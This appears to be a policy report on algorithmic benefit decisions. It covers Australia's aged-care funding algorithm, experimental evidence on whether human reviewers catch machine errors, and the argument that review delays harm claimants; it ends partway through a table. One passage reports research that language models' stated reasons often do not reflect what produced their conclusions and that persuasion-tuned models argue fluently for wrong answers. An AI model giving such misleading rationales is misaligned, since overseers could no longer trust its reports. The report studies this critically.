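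The June figure cannot be compared directly with either 2025 figure, because each covers a different queue. The priority algorithm cannot shorten the average wait, since moving one person up the queue moves others down, but it could help the most urgent cases if it identified them reliably. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* reports that one family complained to the Commonwealth Ombudsman that their mother faced a wait of 10 to 11 months despite a progressive neurological disease. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) reports that a 91-year-old man in Melbourne died during a ten-month wait.

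More than 6,400 people died while waiting for their Support at Home funding, according to figures from earlier in 2026 that HeadTopics cites. Under the old system, more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care they had been assessed as needing, according to a campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, which attributes the count to the television programme Four Corners. Many people in these queues were old and ill, so neither number measures how many deaths earlier care would have prevented. Assessors had discretion then, but that had not solved the problem of waiting. In the *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026), the Inspector-General of Aged Care said that long waits, flaws in the tool and higher costs to users were together speeding up older people's decline.

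### What the review requests can show

An applicant who disagrees with a funding level has 28 days to ask the department in writing to reconsider it. The department received 989 such requests between the launch and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25, Liao reports. That is about ten times as many a month. By early June the department had finalised 606 of them:

| How the request ended | Number | Share of the 606 |
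|---|---|---|
| Department kept the decision | 92 | 15% |
| Department varied the decision or set it aside | 132 | 22% |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 | 35% |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Outcome not listed | 65 | 11% |

Critics can point out that the department changed 132 (59%) of the 224 decisions it either kept or changed. The government can reply that few people complain. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If that pace has roughly continued, fewer than 1% of assessments since the launch have led to a request for review.

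Neither percentage is an error rate. People with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review, so 59% is too high an estimate for everyone assessed. The figure of under 1% is probably too low, because many people do not know they can complain or do not have the energy to. HelloCare notes that some in the sector explain the low review rate this way. The rise in requests is also hard to interpret, since a new programme with heavy press coverage would attract more complaints even if its decisions were no worse. The 215 withdrawals could include cases where the person got what they wanted some other way, gave up or died.

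A more fundamental problem with using reviews to measure accuracy is that the Rules fix the criteria for each level. A reviewer who has to follow them can check only whether the assessor entered the right answers and the algorithm processed them correctly. The department might therefore uphold a decision that follows the Rules but gives someone far too little care, and it might change another only because the assessor ticked the wrong box.

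One provider reported that the share of its clients' assessments ending in rejection rose from almost nothing to 38% (HelloCare, 2026). Ageing Australia, an industry body, says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect results (Aged Care Insite, *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*). These are good reasons to investigate, but one provider's clients may be unusual, and an industry body looking for mistakes will collect the cases that went wrong. Providers also earn more when their clients receive more funding.

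### The Ombudsman's findings

Two months before the launch, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a warning prompted by one man's complaint. *What if the computer is wrong* (2025) explains why agencies need to be willing to check automated decisions. Anderson began investigating the aged-care tool in April 2026 and reported on 26 October.

He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not followed the Robodebt inquiry's two recommendations on automated decisions. Orange City Life reports that, in his view, a reasonable person "would lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". This is awkward for the government, because it removed the override for the sake of consistency.

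Anderson called the tool a "technological black box" because the public could not see how it turned answers into results. A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that the tool was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. The two statements are compatible because the formula was simple enough to publish, but the department had not published all of it. The department released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, but Anderson was not yet sure that outsiders could use it to reproduce a person's result.

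The department defended the tool by citing the 2023 trial and the 200,000 later assessments that had informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier law.

He recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision if a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. He argued that some results will be inappropriate and that the people best placed to notice have no power to act. The department only "noted" the recommendation. His investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong, so it does not show that the algorithm makes more mistakes than assessors did.

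The ombudsman also found that the department had not verified that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*. This complicates the case for an override. An override relies on the assessor's judgement, so the department would have to fix this problem first.

### The difference between override and escalation

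The government has responded by adding ways to question a result, but assessors and delegates still cannot replace it. In early June 2026 it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, a fatal illness that gradually paralyses the body, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated the urgency of their cases. From 29 June, delegates could send a completed assessment back to the assessor for correction and see the results before and after. In The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*, Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called this a "potential workaround" rather than a fix. The government has also added an escalation pathway that lets assessors refer difficult cases to the department, though Liao notes that the algorithm still determines funding. Anderson doubted that this was enough.

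A man with a rapidly worsening illness, for example, may still be able to dress himself this week. His assessor records this accurately, and the algorithm assigns him level 3. The delegate can see that he will need far more help within months.

- With an **override**, the delegate writes down the reason and sets a higher level before the decision takes effect.
- With **editing**, the delegate can do nothing honestly, because every answer is correct.
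- With **escalation**, the delegate refers the case to someone else, and the man waits while that person considers it.

Editing also creates a temptation to falsify answers. A delegate who can compare the two results will learn which answers raise the funding level, and a sympathetic assessor might record that the man cannot dress himself when he can. He would get his care, but his file would be false and the department would not learn that its formula had failed him.

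According to EconoTimes, the government expects a further route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms to report in the first half of that year. The new route will help this man only if the reviewer is allowed to set a different level when all the answers are right, and he would still have to wait for a second official to recognise what the first could already see.

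Parliament has been considering a more direct solution, a bill that would let qualified assessors depart from the algorithm. The bill, from the opposition senator Anne Ruston and co-sponsored by the Greens and Pocock, would also require decision letters to explain how the assessor's judgement contributed, and would give people assessed since the launch a right to reassessment. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026, although the governing Labor Party opposed it, and that Rae promised a mechanism of the government's own. According to the petition, the government is blocking the bill in the House of Representatives.

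In November, the Senate committee examining Support at Home also recommended changing the law so that clinicians can override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). The recommendation was one of 19 in an interim report. The committee wants clinicians to be able to override the result during the assessment, so that people don't need a separate review. It has extended its inquiry until November 2027, and its Labor members will not comment further until the final report.

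According to Aged Care Insite, the bill's override applies when the tool has underestimated a person's needs or priority. Used that way, it could only help applicants, but assessors in some regions might use it so freely that the old regional differences returned. The department's system already asks for a reason when an assessor overrides the algorithm to recommend a short-term service, and staff monitor how often this happens. The department could do the same for funding levels and examine any region with an unusual number of overrides.

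Those records would also show where the algorithm's results differ from the judgments of the people who have met the applicants. At the April hearing, officials could not say how many times delegates had challenged a result.

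## Whether human reviewers catch a machine's errors

Giving Australia's aged-care assessors back the power to change a funding level would help older people only if the assessors used it in the right cases. Every human-in-the-loop requirement assumes that reviewers will do this. An official who considers each refusal can prevent harm by catching the software's errors, but can also cause harm by replacing a correct result with a wrong one.

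The catch rate is the share of the machine's wrong results that a reviewer finds and corrects, so it measures only the benefit of review. A reviewer who overturned every refusal would catch every wrong one, but would also pay everyone who did not qualify. An agency therefore needs to know how often its reviewers change results that were right. Many experiments report only overall accuracy, which combines the two rates. Michigan's investigators let many false fraud findings through, but their agency's rules required those findings, so their record is a poor guide to how reviewers perform when they are free to disagree.

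### Telling good advice from bad

The early experiments were discouraging. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again if released. Each read short profiles of 25 defendants whose later behaviour the researchers already knew. Some participants also saw a risk score from a statistical model.

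Participants earned more money for better predictions. Each prediction scored 1 − (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability of trouble and o is 1 if trouble followed and 0 if not. If a defendant behaved well, a prediction of 50% scored 0.75 and a prediction of 0% scored 1. The researchers also counted false alarms, in which a participant rated a well-behaved defendant as likely to cause trouble.

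| | False alarm rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| People without the model's score | 17.7% | 0.756 |
| People who saw the model's score | 14.8% | 0.786 |
| The model alone | 10.1% | 0.807 |

Seeing the model's score made participants more accurate, but they would have been more accurate still if they had copied it. They departed from the score in 59% of their predictions, and doing so tended to make them less accurate. More confident participants made less accurate predictions. Participants' opinions of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw. They also raised the model's score more often for Black defendants (30% of predictions) than for white defendants (22%).

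Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, then tested several ways of presenting the score, with 1,156 people judging defendants and 732 judging whether borrowers would repay a loan. Some participants saw an explanation of the score. Others learned the actual outcome after each prediction, or started with the model's answer already filled in. Asking people to make their own prediction before seeing the model's worked best across the two settings. But people in all of these conditions were unable to judge how accurate the model was, or to rely on it more when it was more accurate.

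These participants were members of the public earning a few dollars, and a trained official might do better. But the best evidence on professionals is not much more encouraging. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gave 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany AI recommendations about whom to hire or lend to. Some recommendations came from an AI designed to be fair, and others from an ordinary one that discriminated. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased.

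The professionals were clearly not rubber-stamping the AI's advice, since they rejected nearly half of it, but they were no more likely to reject the discriminatory advice. This may be partly because discrimination is hard to see one case at a time. A loan officer may find one woman's refusal reasonable, and would need hundreds of files to notice that the AI refuses women more often than similar men. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team that published a summary of the study, reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. Choosing better software therefore corrected some of the bias that human review had not.

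The professionals' own biases affected their choices even when the advice was fair. Reviewers may also accept advice mainly when it fits what they already believe, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call "selective adherence" in a 2022 article on public-sector decisions. A caseworker who already distrusts a claimant will see little reason to correct a wrongful refusal.

### Staff who overrode faulty scores

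The most encouraging evidence comes from a telephone hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a software-generated score from 1 to 20 for each family's risk. If a child scored 18 or more for the risk of removal from home, the software labelled the call a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

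A fault then made the system miscalculate some scores, for instance by recording zeros where a family had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff did. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction.

Staff investigated 66% of all the calls that the software labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They therefore overrode about a third of all mandatory labels and 43% of the mistaken ones. The difference of nine percentage points is the evidence that they recognised these mistakes. The 43% figure overstates how many they caught, because staff who overrode a third of all mandatory labels would have overridden many mistaken ones without detecting an error.

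Staff did much better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were often right, since the county opened a case after more than half of the investigations of these underrated families, compared with 15% of the others. Even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, staff were as likely to investigate a high-risk family as when the software had labelled the call mandatory.

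The study treats the recalculated score as correct, though that score could also be wrong about a family, and most of the errors were small. Still, the reviewers were trained and making real decisions, and they clearly did not follow the score on the screen blindly.

It is uncertain why they caught underestimates better than overestimates. Perhaps they feared a missed case of abuse more than an unnecessary visit. If so, benefit officials might be alert to the opposite error. When an American state faces penalties for overpaying food aid but not for improperly denying it, its caseworkers have more reason to look for wrongful grants than wrongful refusals.

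Allegheny's staff also seem to have compensated for the fault without discovering it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff might have noticed it if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. Reviewers can correct for errors in individual families' cases while the underlying fault keeps causing new ones.

### Why skill matters

Allegheny's staff did better than Green and Chen's participants partly because they knew the work and could see information missing from the score. A wider set of experiments is consistent with this. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compared people working with AI against people alone, and then against whichever had done better alone, people or AI.

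Hedges' g expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By this measure, people with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people working alone. But a person and an AI together did worse than whichever was better alone (g = −0.23). The gap was slightly larger for tasks that, like many benefit decisions, involved choosing among fixed options (g = −0.27).

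The relevant comparison depends on how the agency decides claims now. If officials decide them unaided, the evidence suggests that giving them software will usually help. If software already decides them, the agency needs to know whether adding an official would improve on the software alone. Evidence that officials do better with software than without it does not show this.

The most useful finding concerns who was better at the task to begin with. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows both effects, using the same design and an AI of the same accuracy:

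| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. Someone who can recognise a kingfisher can tell when the software has misidentified one, but people who are nearly guessing about hotel reviews will override the software's correct answers as readily as its wrong ones.

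Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) go too far in *Humanwashing* when they infer from these findings that better models may lead to worse outcomes. People who checked hotel reviews with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone, but still far more accurate than people without it. A better model is harder for a reviewer to improve on, but that doesn't mean the final decisions get worse.

In benefits decisions, caseworkers' skill probably varies more between parts of a single claim than between offices. A caseworker is unlikely to be better than software at adding up a household's income, but may well be better at telling whether two sisters at one address buy and cook food together. Someone asked to review the whole result will spend some of their time checking sums that were already right.

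De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish tasks with an answer that a person could in principle find out from forecasts, which leave even the best reviewer uncertain. Green and Chen's participants were forecasting, so their failures are more relevant to fraud scores and predictions of who will find work than to a misread pay stub, which a reviewer can open and check.

### Newer evidence on generative AI

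Nearly all of this research predates the language models that agencies now buy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the figures. Their October 2026 results cover 420 papers. Much as in the earlier research, people with generative AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone.

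The loss looks larger than in the 2024 analysis, but the margins of error overlap, so this is not good evidence that teamwork is getting worse. The experiments also vary greatly, and some involved writing or creating with AI rather than making decisions. The analysis therefore doesn't measure how often a caseworker would catch errors in a drafted refusal. Still, it weakens the argument that the old problem disappeared once software could produce explanations in ordinary language.

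Findings are mixed on whether explaining an AI's advice helps the people who use it. Green cites older studies in which explanations led people to trust advice even when it was wrong, and the 2024 analysis found no significant effect. But in the 2026 analysis, people improved more over their unaided performance when the AI's advice came with an explanation. This doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors. If the AI is usually right, an explanation that only makes people agree more often will also raise their average performance, even if they catch no more of its mistakes than before, or fewer.

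### Why reviewers accept wrong results

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, can lead a reviewer to make two kinds of error. In an omission error, the reviewer misses a problem because the software raised no alert. A caseworker might not notice, for example, that a family's childcare costs are missing from the calculation. In a commission error, the reviewer follows the software's bad advice despite evidence against it. A caseworker might stop a payment because of "unreported wages" even though the file contains a letter showing that the job had ended.

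Even people whose job requires suspicion can trust a machine too readily. Green describes a study in which London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. He adds that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output.

Reviewers can miss errors without being lazy. People rely more on a system they have seen perform well, so better software makes it harder to stay alert for the mistakes that remain. A caseworker who has just checked ninety correct results has learned that checking rarely finds anything, and gives the ninety-first file less attention.

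Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. American judges, for instance, often override recommendations to release defendants, which keeps more people in jail. One benefits office could have both problems if a new recruit approves everything the tool recommends and a colleague who once got into trouble over a false alert ignores every alert.

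People rely more on automation when they are pressed for time or their tasks are complicated, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review. Both conditions tend to be common in benefit offices. Missing information matters at least as much. If the screen shows only the wage figure that the software extracted, even a conscientious reviewer cannot catch a scanning error, because she has no scan to compare the figure with.

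A score can also change how much weight people give to risk. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about releasing defendants or granting government loans for home improvements. The study separated participants' estimates of risk from the weight they gave to it. Seeing a score made their estimates more accurate, but it also made them less willing to lend at every level of risk they perceived, which cut government aid by 8.3%.

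A fraud score might make caseworkers refuse more claims in the same way, by leading them to think about fraud more than hunger. The rate at which reviewers catch the machine's errors would not measure this effect, because the score itself could be accurate.

### The cost of disagreeing

An official who agrees with the software usually has to do nothing more, while one who disagrees may have to write a justification. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues raise this concern in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) about Avola, a program that caseworkers in a Dutch city use when deciding who qualifies for welfare. Avola applies coded legal rules and recommends a result, but the caseworker makes the decision. Quality assurance staff then check whether any departure from the recommendation was justified.

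The researchers suggest that caseworkers short of time might accept Avola's recommendation rather than write a report that somebody else will scrutinise. In their example, a government database is out of date, and Avola wrongly recommends refusing a claim. A caseworker who thinks Avola simply applies the law may not suspect the data, and one who does must decide whether the case is worth the extra work.

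This account is plausible, but it isn't evidence that Dutch caseworkers behave this way. The study involved eight people from the city government, ombudsmen's offices and campaign groups, and none was a caseworker. The city could not answer the question either, because it did not track errors. In its own assessment, the city said mistakes happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

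Some control over overrides is reasonable, since an official could use them to favour friends or punish people he dislikes. Requiring approval does not always stop staff from disagreeing, at least where managers expect them to disagree. In Allegheny, staff overrode about a third of the mandatory labels even though they needed a supervisor's approval. In Poland's job centres, where some managers discouraged or banned overrides, staff were much less able to use their formal power to disagree.

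### The time it takes to check a language model

A fraud score only estimates a probability, so the official still has to look at the person's circumstances and decide what to do. But a language model can read the file, work out what matters and write the decision, which is most of what the official used to do.

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that human oversight of a model's analysis is incoherent if the model is meant to save labour. To find a mistake in the analysis, a reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out, and either way no longer needs the model's version. Their examples come from policing, but the reasoning applies equally to disability claims.

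Suppose an official takes 40 minutes to read a claimant's medical file and 20 minutes to write the decision. A model summarizes the file and drafts the decision almost at once, but its summary leaves out a physiotherapist's letter saying the claimant can no longer climb stairs.

- If the official reads the whole file and then spends five minutes correcting the draft, the job takes 45 minutes instead of 60. The official will probably find the letter.
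- If the official spends five minutes reading only the summary and the draft, the job takes five minutes. Nothing in either document reveals that the letter exists.

Most of the larger time saving comes from not reading the file, and reading it would have exposed the mistake. The argument is somewhat too strong as a general rule, because an official who reads everything still saves 15 minutes of writing. Some claims are also much quicker to check than to produce. If the draft says that a doctor diagnosed arthritis and gives the page number, the official can confirm it in seconds. Omissions take much longer to find, because the draft can't give a page number for something the model left out.

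The official also can't rely on how well the draft argues its case. Relins and Birks cite research showing that the reasons a model gives for a conclusion often do not reflect what produced it. They also describe experiments with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A benefits agency presumably wouldn't tune its software to persuade, but a model may still argue fluently for a wrong conclusion. The official would then lack the warning that muddled reasoning provides in a colleague's memo.

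### False reassurance and misplaced blame

Green argues from the evidence that people cannot reliably perform the oversight that the rules require. He also argues that the rules do harm, because they make faulty software look safe enough to use and leave junior staff to take the blame when it fails.

Green's main example of false reassurance is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending. The court worried about the score's errors and biases, but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and received a list of the concerns. He objects that this passed the problem to individual judges without solving it. If the score was too unreliable to use without a judge's oversight, the court needed some evidence that judges could correct it.

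When an agency buys benefits software, someone may ask about errors at a public meeting, and the questions may stop once an official answers that a caseworker makes every final decision. Wilson and colleagues call such reassurance "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how green they are. They suggest asking what effect the human has and whether anyone has shown it.

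When human review fails, blame tends to fall on the person with the least control. For example, a manager might allow caseworkers four minutes for each file. If a caseworker approves a refusal based on a misread pay stub and a family loses its food aid, the manager can point to the caseworker's signature, even though four minutes was not enough time to open the stub. An organisation can also promote an algorithm's accuracy while playing down its influence on decisions. According to Green, Austria's employment service praised its job-prospects algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics complained, it described the results as only a "second opinion" for staff to review.

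It is harder to accept Green's claim that oversight rules would make agency leaders less accountable even if reviewers were good at their work. Australia's Robodebt scheme removed most of its human checks, and senior officials still avoided responsibility for years, so removing reviewers doesn't automatically shift blame to leaders. Green's examples also show that leaders use human review to defend their software, but not how often they would have rejected the software without that review.

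His criticism is strongest where nobody has tested the reviewers, and he would require agencies to produce evidence from such tests and win public approval before using a tool. But his first conclusion is too pessimistic to apply to every kind of review. He acknowledges the Allegheny study as an exception, and it gives some idea of the evidence an agency would have to provide.

### Conditions for useful review

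Allegheny's staff had heard or read the original report about the child, and could look up the family's records themselves even when the software had misread them. A benefits reviewer would similarly need the pay stub, the medical letter, ideally a way to phone the claimant, and enough time to use them.

They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired later would do as well. An agency could help staff maintain this skill by giving them some files without the software's answer. This would take extra time, but it would also show how often staff and the software reach different results.

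Green and Chen's participants did best when they made their own prediction before seeing the model's. An official who sees the software's "refuse" first may look only for evidence that supports it. Having already written down "eligible" gives the official a reason to look again. Deciding first takes as long as working without software, so an agency might reserve it for refusals that depend on judgement.

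A reviewer is likely to help more on the parts of a claim that people handle better than software does. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though those studies may have differed in other ways. For food aid, the software could do the arithmetic while the official checks who shares meals and whether the documents support the figures.

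Disagreeing with the machine should not be much harder for caseworkers than agreeing with it. If quality staff examine only the overrides, caseworkers will learn that approval is safe. Checking a sample of approvals just as closely would make careless approvals as risky for caseworkers as careless overrides. Research on automation bias offers some support for this, since people rely less on automation when they expect to answer for their decisions.

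An agency can measure its reviewers' catch rate, the share of the software's errors that they correct. It could invent 100 claims, put known errors in 50 of the software's results, and mix the files into the ordinary queue. If reviewers correct 20 of the 50 errors, their catch rate is 40%. If they also change five of the 50 correct results, they introduce errors into 10% of them. The test would also help the agency assign blame fairly. If one caseworker misses an error that everyone else finds, she may need more training. If nearly everyone misses it, the agency should look at the time limit, the screen and any missing documents before it disciplines the person who signed the letter.

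## The argument that waiting for a human harms claimants

A reviewer who catches most of the software's errors still takes time to do it, and claimants have to get by while they wait. Opponents of human-in-the-loop requirements think this delay can do more harm than the errors would. Their argument has four premises:

1. Waiting for a life-sustaining benefit does serious harm.
2. Compulsory human review makes people wait longer.
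3. Automation would shorten the wait without adding worse errors.
4. No better remedy, such as hiring more staff, is available.

The argument applies mainly to people not yet receiving the benefit. A family facing a cut to its food aid loses nothing from a slow decision as long as the payments continue.

### Deaths in the queue

The most often quoted figures come from American disability claims. The Social Security Administration (SSA) runs two programmes for people who are too ill or disabled to work, one for those with a work record and one for those with very little money. About 30,000 people died in fiscal year 2023 while waiting for a decision on a first claim or an appeal, according to Nextgov/FCW's *30,000 died in fiscal 2023 waiting for disability decisions from Social Security* (2024). On average, more than 1.6 million people were waiting that year. The agency's own actuaries estimated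 the number of deaths, according to NOSSCR's *Deaths While Waiting for a Disability Decision* (2025).

An earlier audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, covered only people appealing a refusal. Almost 110,000 of them died while waiting between 2008 and 2019, and 50,000 filed for bankruptcy between 2014 and 2019, CBS News reported in *Almost 110,000 Americans died while waiting for a Social Security disability hearing*. The median wait reached 839 days in 2015.

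As in Australia's aged-care queues, a death during the wait was not necessarily caused by it. Many disability claimants would have died even if the agency had paid them on the first day. The 2023 figures amount to just under two deaths a year for every 100 people in the queue. We would need the death rate among equally ill people who were paid promptly to know how many of those deaths the delay caused. ThinkAdvisor (2024) reports that Martin O'Malley, who ran the agency at the time, called the 30,000 who died a small percentage of those waiting, although he was arguing for faster decisions.

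Some of the people who died would not have qualified anyway. In the GAO's audit, 49% of the people whose appeals had finished eventually received benefits. But those 49% had spent months or years without money the agency later agreed to pay.

A delay could plausibly kill someone, because claimants are often waiting for health insurance as well as an income. The head of an association of claimants' representatives told Nextgov/FCW that an extra month could be the one in which a curable disease becomes fatal. A lawyer in Philadelphia described clients who lost their homes or their heat and light, and whose health declined before they died. These accounts are believable, but we can't tell from them whether delay caused 300 of the 30,000 deaths or 10,000.

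Comparing fast cases with slow ones would not settle this either, because state offices give priority to claimants who say they are terminally ill. The fast cases therefore include many people who are about to die, which could make quick decisions appear to cause deaths. Researchers need differences in waiting time that are unrelated to how ill people are.

### What slow examiners reveal

Autor, Maestas and colleagues (2015), in *Does Delay Cause Decay?*, found such differences. State offices make the first decision on a disability claim, and they assign similar claims to their examiners more or less at random. Among examiners who decided claims in 2005, the slowest tenth took an average of 1.9 months longer per case than the fastest tenth. Examiners' speed was unrelated to how often they approved claims, so if people who got a slow examiner did worse afterwards, the delay was the likely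 cause.

An extra 2.1 months of processing (one standard deviation) reduced the share of applicants who later worked at a substantial level by 0.36 percentage points, or 3.5%, and reduced later earnings by $178 a year, or 5.1%. The effect on work was concentrated among people who won benefits at the first attempt, and for them it lasted at least six years. Applicants have strong reasons not to work while a claim is pending, and the longer they stay out of work, the harder it seems to be to return.

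A further test supports this explanation. Disability insurance pays nothing for the first five months after a disability begins, and people cannot start a protected trial period of work until those months have passed. Autor and colleagues found that delays caused harm when they pushed approval past the five months, but found no significant effect from delays within that period.

This is good evidence that delay itself causes harm, but it measures harm only to people who might have worked again. It provides little evidence about claimants who never could, and none about deaths. Researchers could use the same method to compare death rates among claimants with fast and slow examiners, which would be far more informative than counting the people who died while waiting.

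Even without that evidence, the first premise is hard to reject. Someone who wins disability insurance late can receive up to 17 months of missed payments, without interest. That repays most of the money, but it doesn't reverse an eviction. The premise is stronger as a claim about hardship than as a claim about tens of thousands of avoidable deaths.

### Merit staffing and the deadlines

For some American benefits, the law requires that civil servants hired on merit make certain decisions. Ho and colleagues trace this rule, known as merit staffing, to the 1930s, when Congress first left states free to choose who would run their new unemployment programmes. Payments soon ran weeks late, and critics blamed officials who owed their jobs to political connections. In 1939 Congress required states to hire on merit, partly to fix such delays, though people now blame the rule for causing them.

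The rule is unclear about software. Federal guidance from January 2021 reserves four unemployment tasks for merit staff: advising claimants on whether they are eligible, analysing the facts to decide a claim, making the decision, and directly supervising the people who do any of these. Read literally, the guidance would rule out much of the software states have been buying. Yet a federal handbook from 2012 accepts that some states let software decide certain issues alone, provided the facts "lead to only one conclusion".

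Under SNAP food aid rules, only merit staff may interview applicants or certify that they qualify. According to a study for the US Department of Agriculture, this means a merit worker must make the final decision in every case, though the regulation does not contain those words. On that reading, software can prepare a case but cannot approve, deny or change a benefit. The department's summary of the study acknowledged that a worker still has to review everything the software updates, so each task may get shorter but the number of tasks stays the same.

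The US Department of Labor expects states to make 87% of first unemployment payments within two or three weeks, depending on the state, and SNAP has its 30-day deadline. Ho and colleagues argue that a state with too few merit staff has to either miss the deadline or break the staffing rule.

In 2023, twenty states handled fewer than 80% of SNAP applications by the deadline, and Alaska handled only 39% on time. But Alaska's officials said they had 142 people deciding applications and needed nearly 200. With 200, the state could presumably have met the deadline while following the staffing rule, so its delays are evidence of a staff shortage at least as much as of a bad rule.

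Safeguards can also cause delay by covering too much. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) criticises proposals that would apply the same protections to every use of AI in benefits. Suppose claimants could refuse any use of AI, even a program that checks whether a form is blank. If many did, the agency would have to run a manual system alongside the automated one, and everyone's claim could take longer. This is a sound objection to a broad rule, but it has less force against a rule that requires a person only for the decision itself.

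### How a five-minute check becomes a two-week wait

A short review can cause a long delay if an office has no time to spare. Suppose ten officials each work 40 hours a week, or 400 hours in all. They receive 1,000 claims a week and spend 20 minutes on each, which takes about 333 hours, so no queue builds up.

A new rule then adds a five-minute check to every claim. Each week's claims now take about 417 hours, and the officials can finish only 960 of them, so the queue grows by 40 claims a week. After 50 weeks it contains 2,000 claims, and a new applicant waits about two weeks for somebody to open the file.

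With an eleventh official, the office could handle 1,056 claims a week, and the queue would start to shrink. If each claim had originally taken 15 minutes, the officials could have added the check without creating a queue. The second premise is therefore true of overstretched offices but mostly false of well-staffed ones.

Removing the human decision-maker also saves little time when claimants are waiting for something else. An unemployment claim can stall for weeks because a former employer hasn't explained why the worker left, and automating the decision would not make the employer answer sooner. In Australia's aged-care system, taking away assessors' power to change a result saved little time because they still had to do the interviews. But sometimes the human check is part of the delay. O'Malley told Nextgov/FCW that a requirement from Congress for a doctor to review disability decisions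 had not helped waiting times.

### Unemployment claims in the pandemic

The collapse of American unemployment insurance in 2020 is the clearest example of an office without enough time to process its claims. Early in the pandemic, states received between 11 and 33 times as many new claims as in the preceding months. Ho and colleagues report that states had been making roughly 90% of first payments within three weeks, but that the share fell to nearly 50% and did not rise above 80% again until 2023. Martin and colleagues put the starting share at 97%, probably because they use the national total while Ho and colleagues average the states. Waits grew much longer on either measure. About 250,000 of the early applicants waited more than 70 days for their first payment.

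States could not quickly hire and train enough staff to keep up with claims. Minnesota's unemployment agency would have needed about 4,000 staff but had 1,500. Florida nearly doubled its workforce, but its claims had grown much faster. New staff usually train for six to eight weeks and take far longer to become fully competent. Experienced colleagues have to stop deciding claims to teach them. After California hired extra people, some tasks took two to five times as long as before.

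The decisions also got worse. Before the pandemic, more than 80% of the decisions that federal auditors sampled met their standard for accuracy and explanation, but the share then dropped below 60%. So claimants waited longer for less reliable decisions, even though human staff were still making them.

The delays don't show that software should have made the payments. States also paid an estimated $100 billion to $135 billion on fraudulent claims during the pandemic, and faster approval might have increased that amount. Old computer systems contributed to the delays along with the lack of staff. But the pandemic is still the strongest case for the second premise, because states could not realistically have hired enough people to keep up with the claims.

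### Why the American disability backlog fell

The queue for a first disability decision has shrunk since 2024, and the SSA credits better technology for part of the improvement. If software did most of the work, that would be strong support for the third premise. The Social Security Administration's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* includes enough figures to test this:

| First disability claims | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
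|---|---|---|
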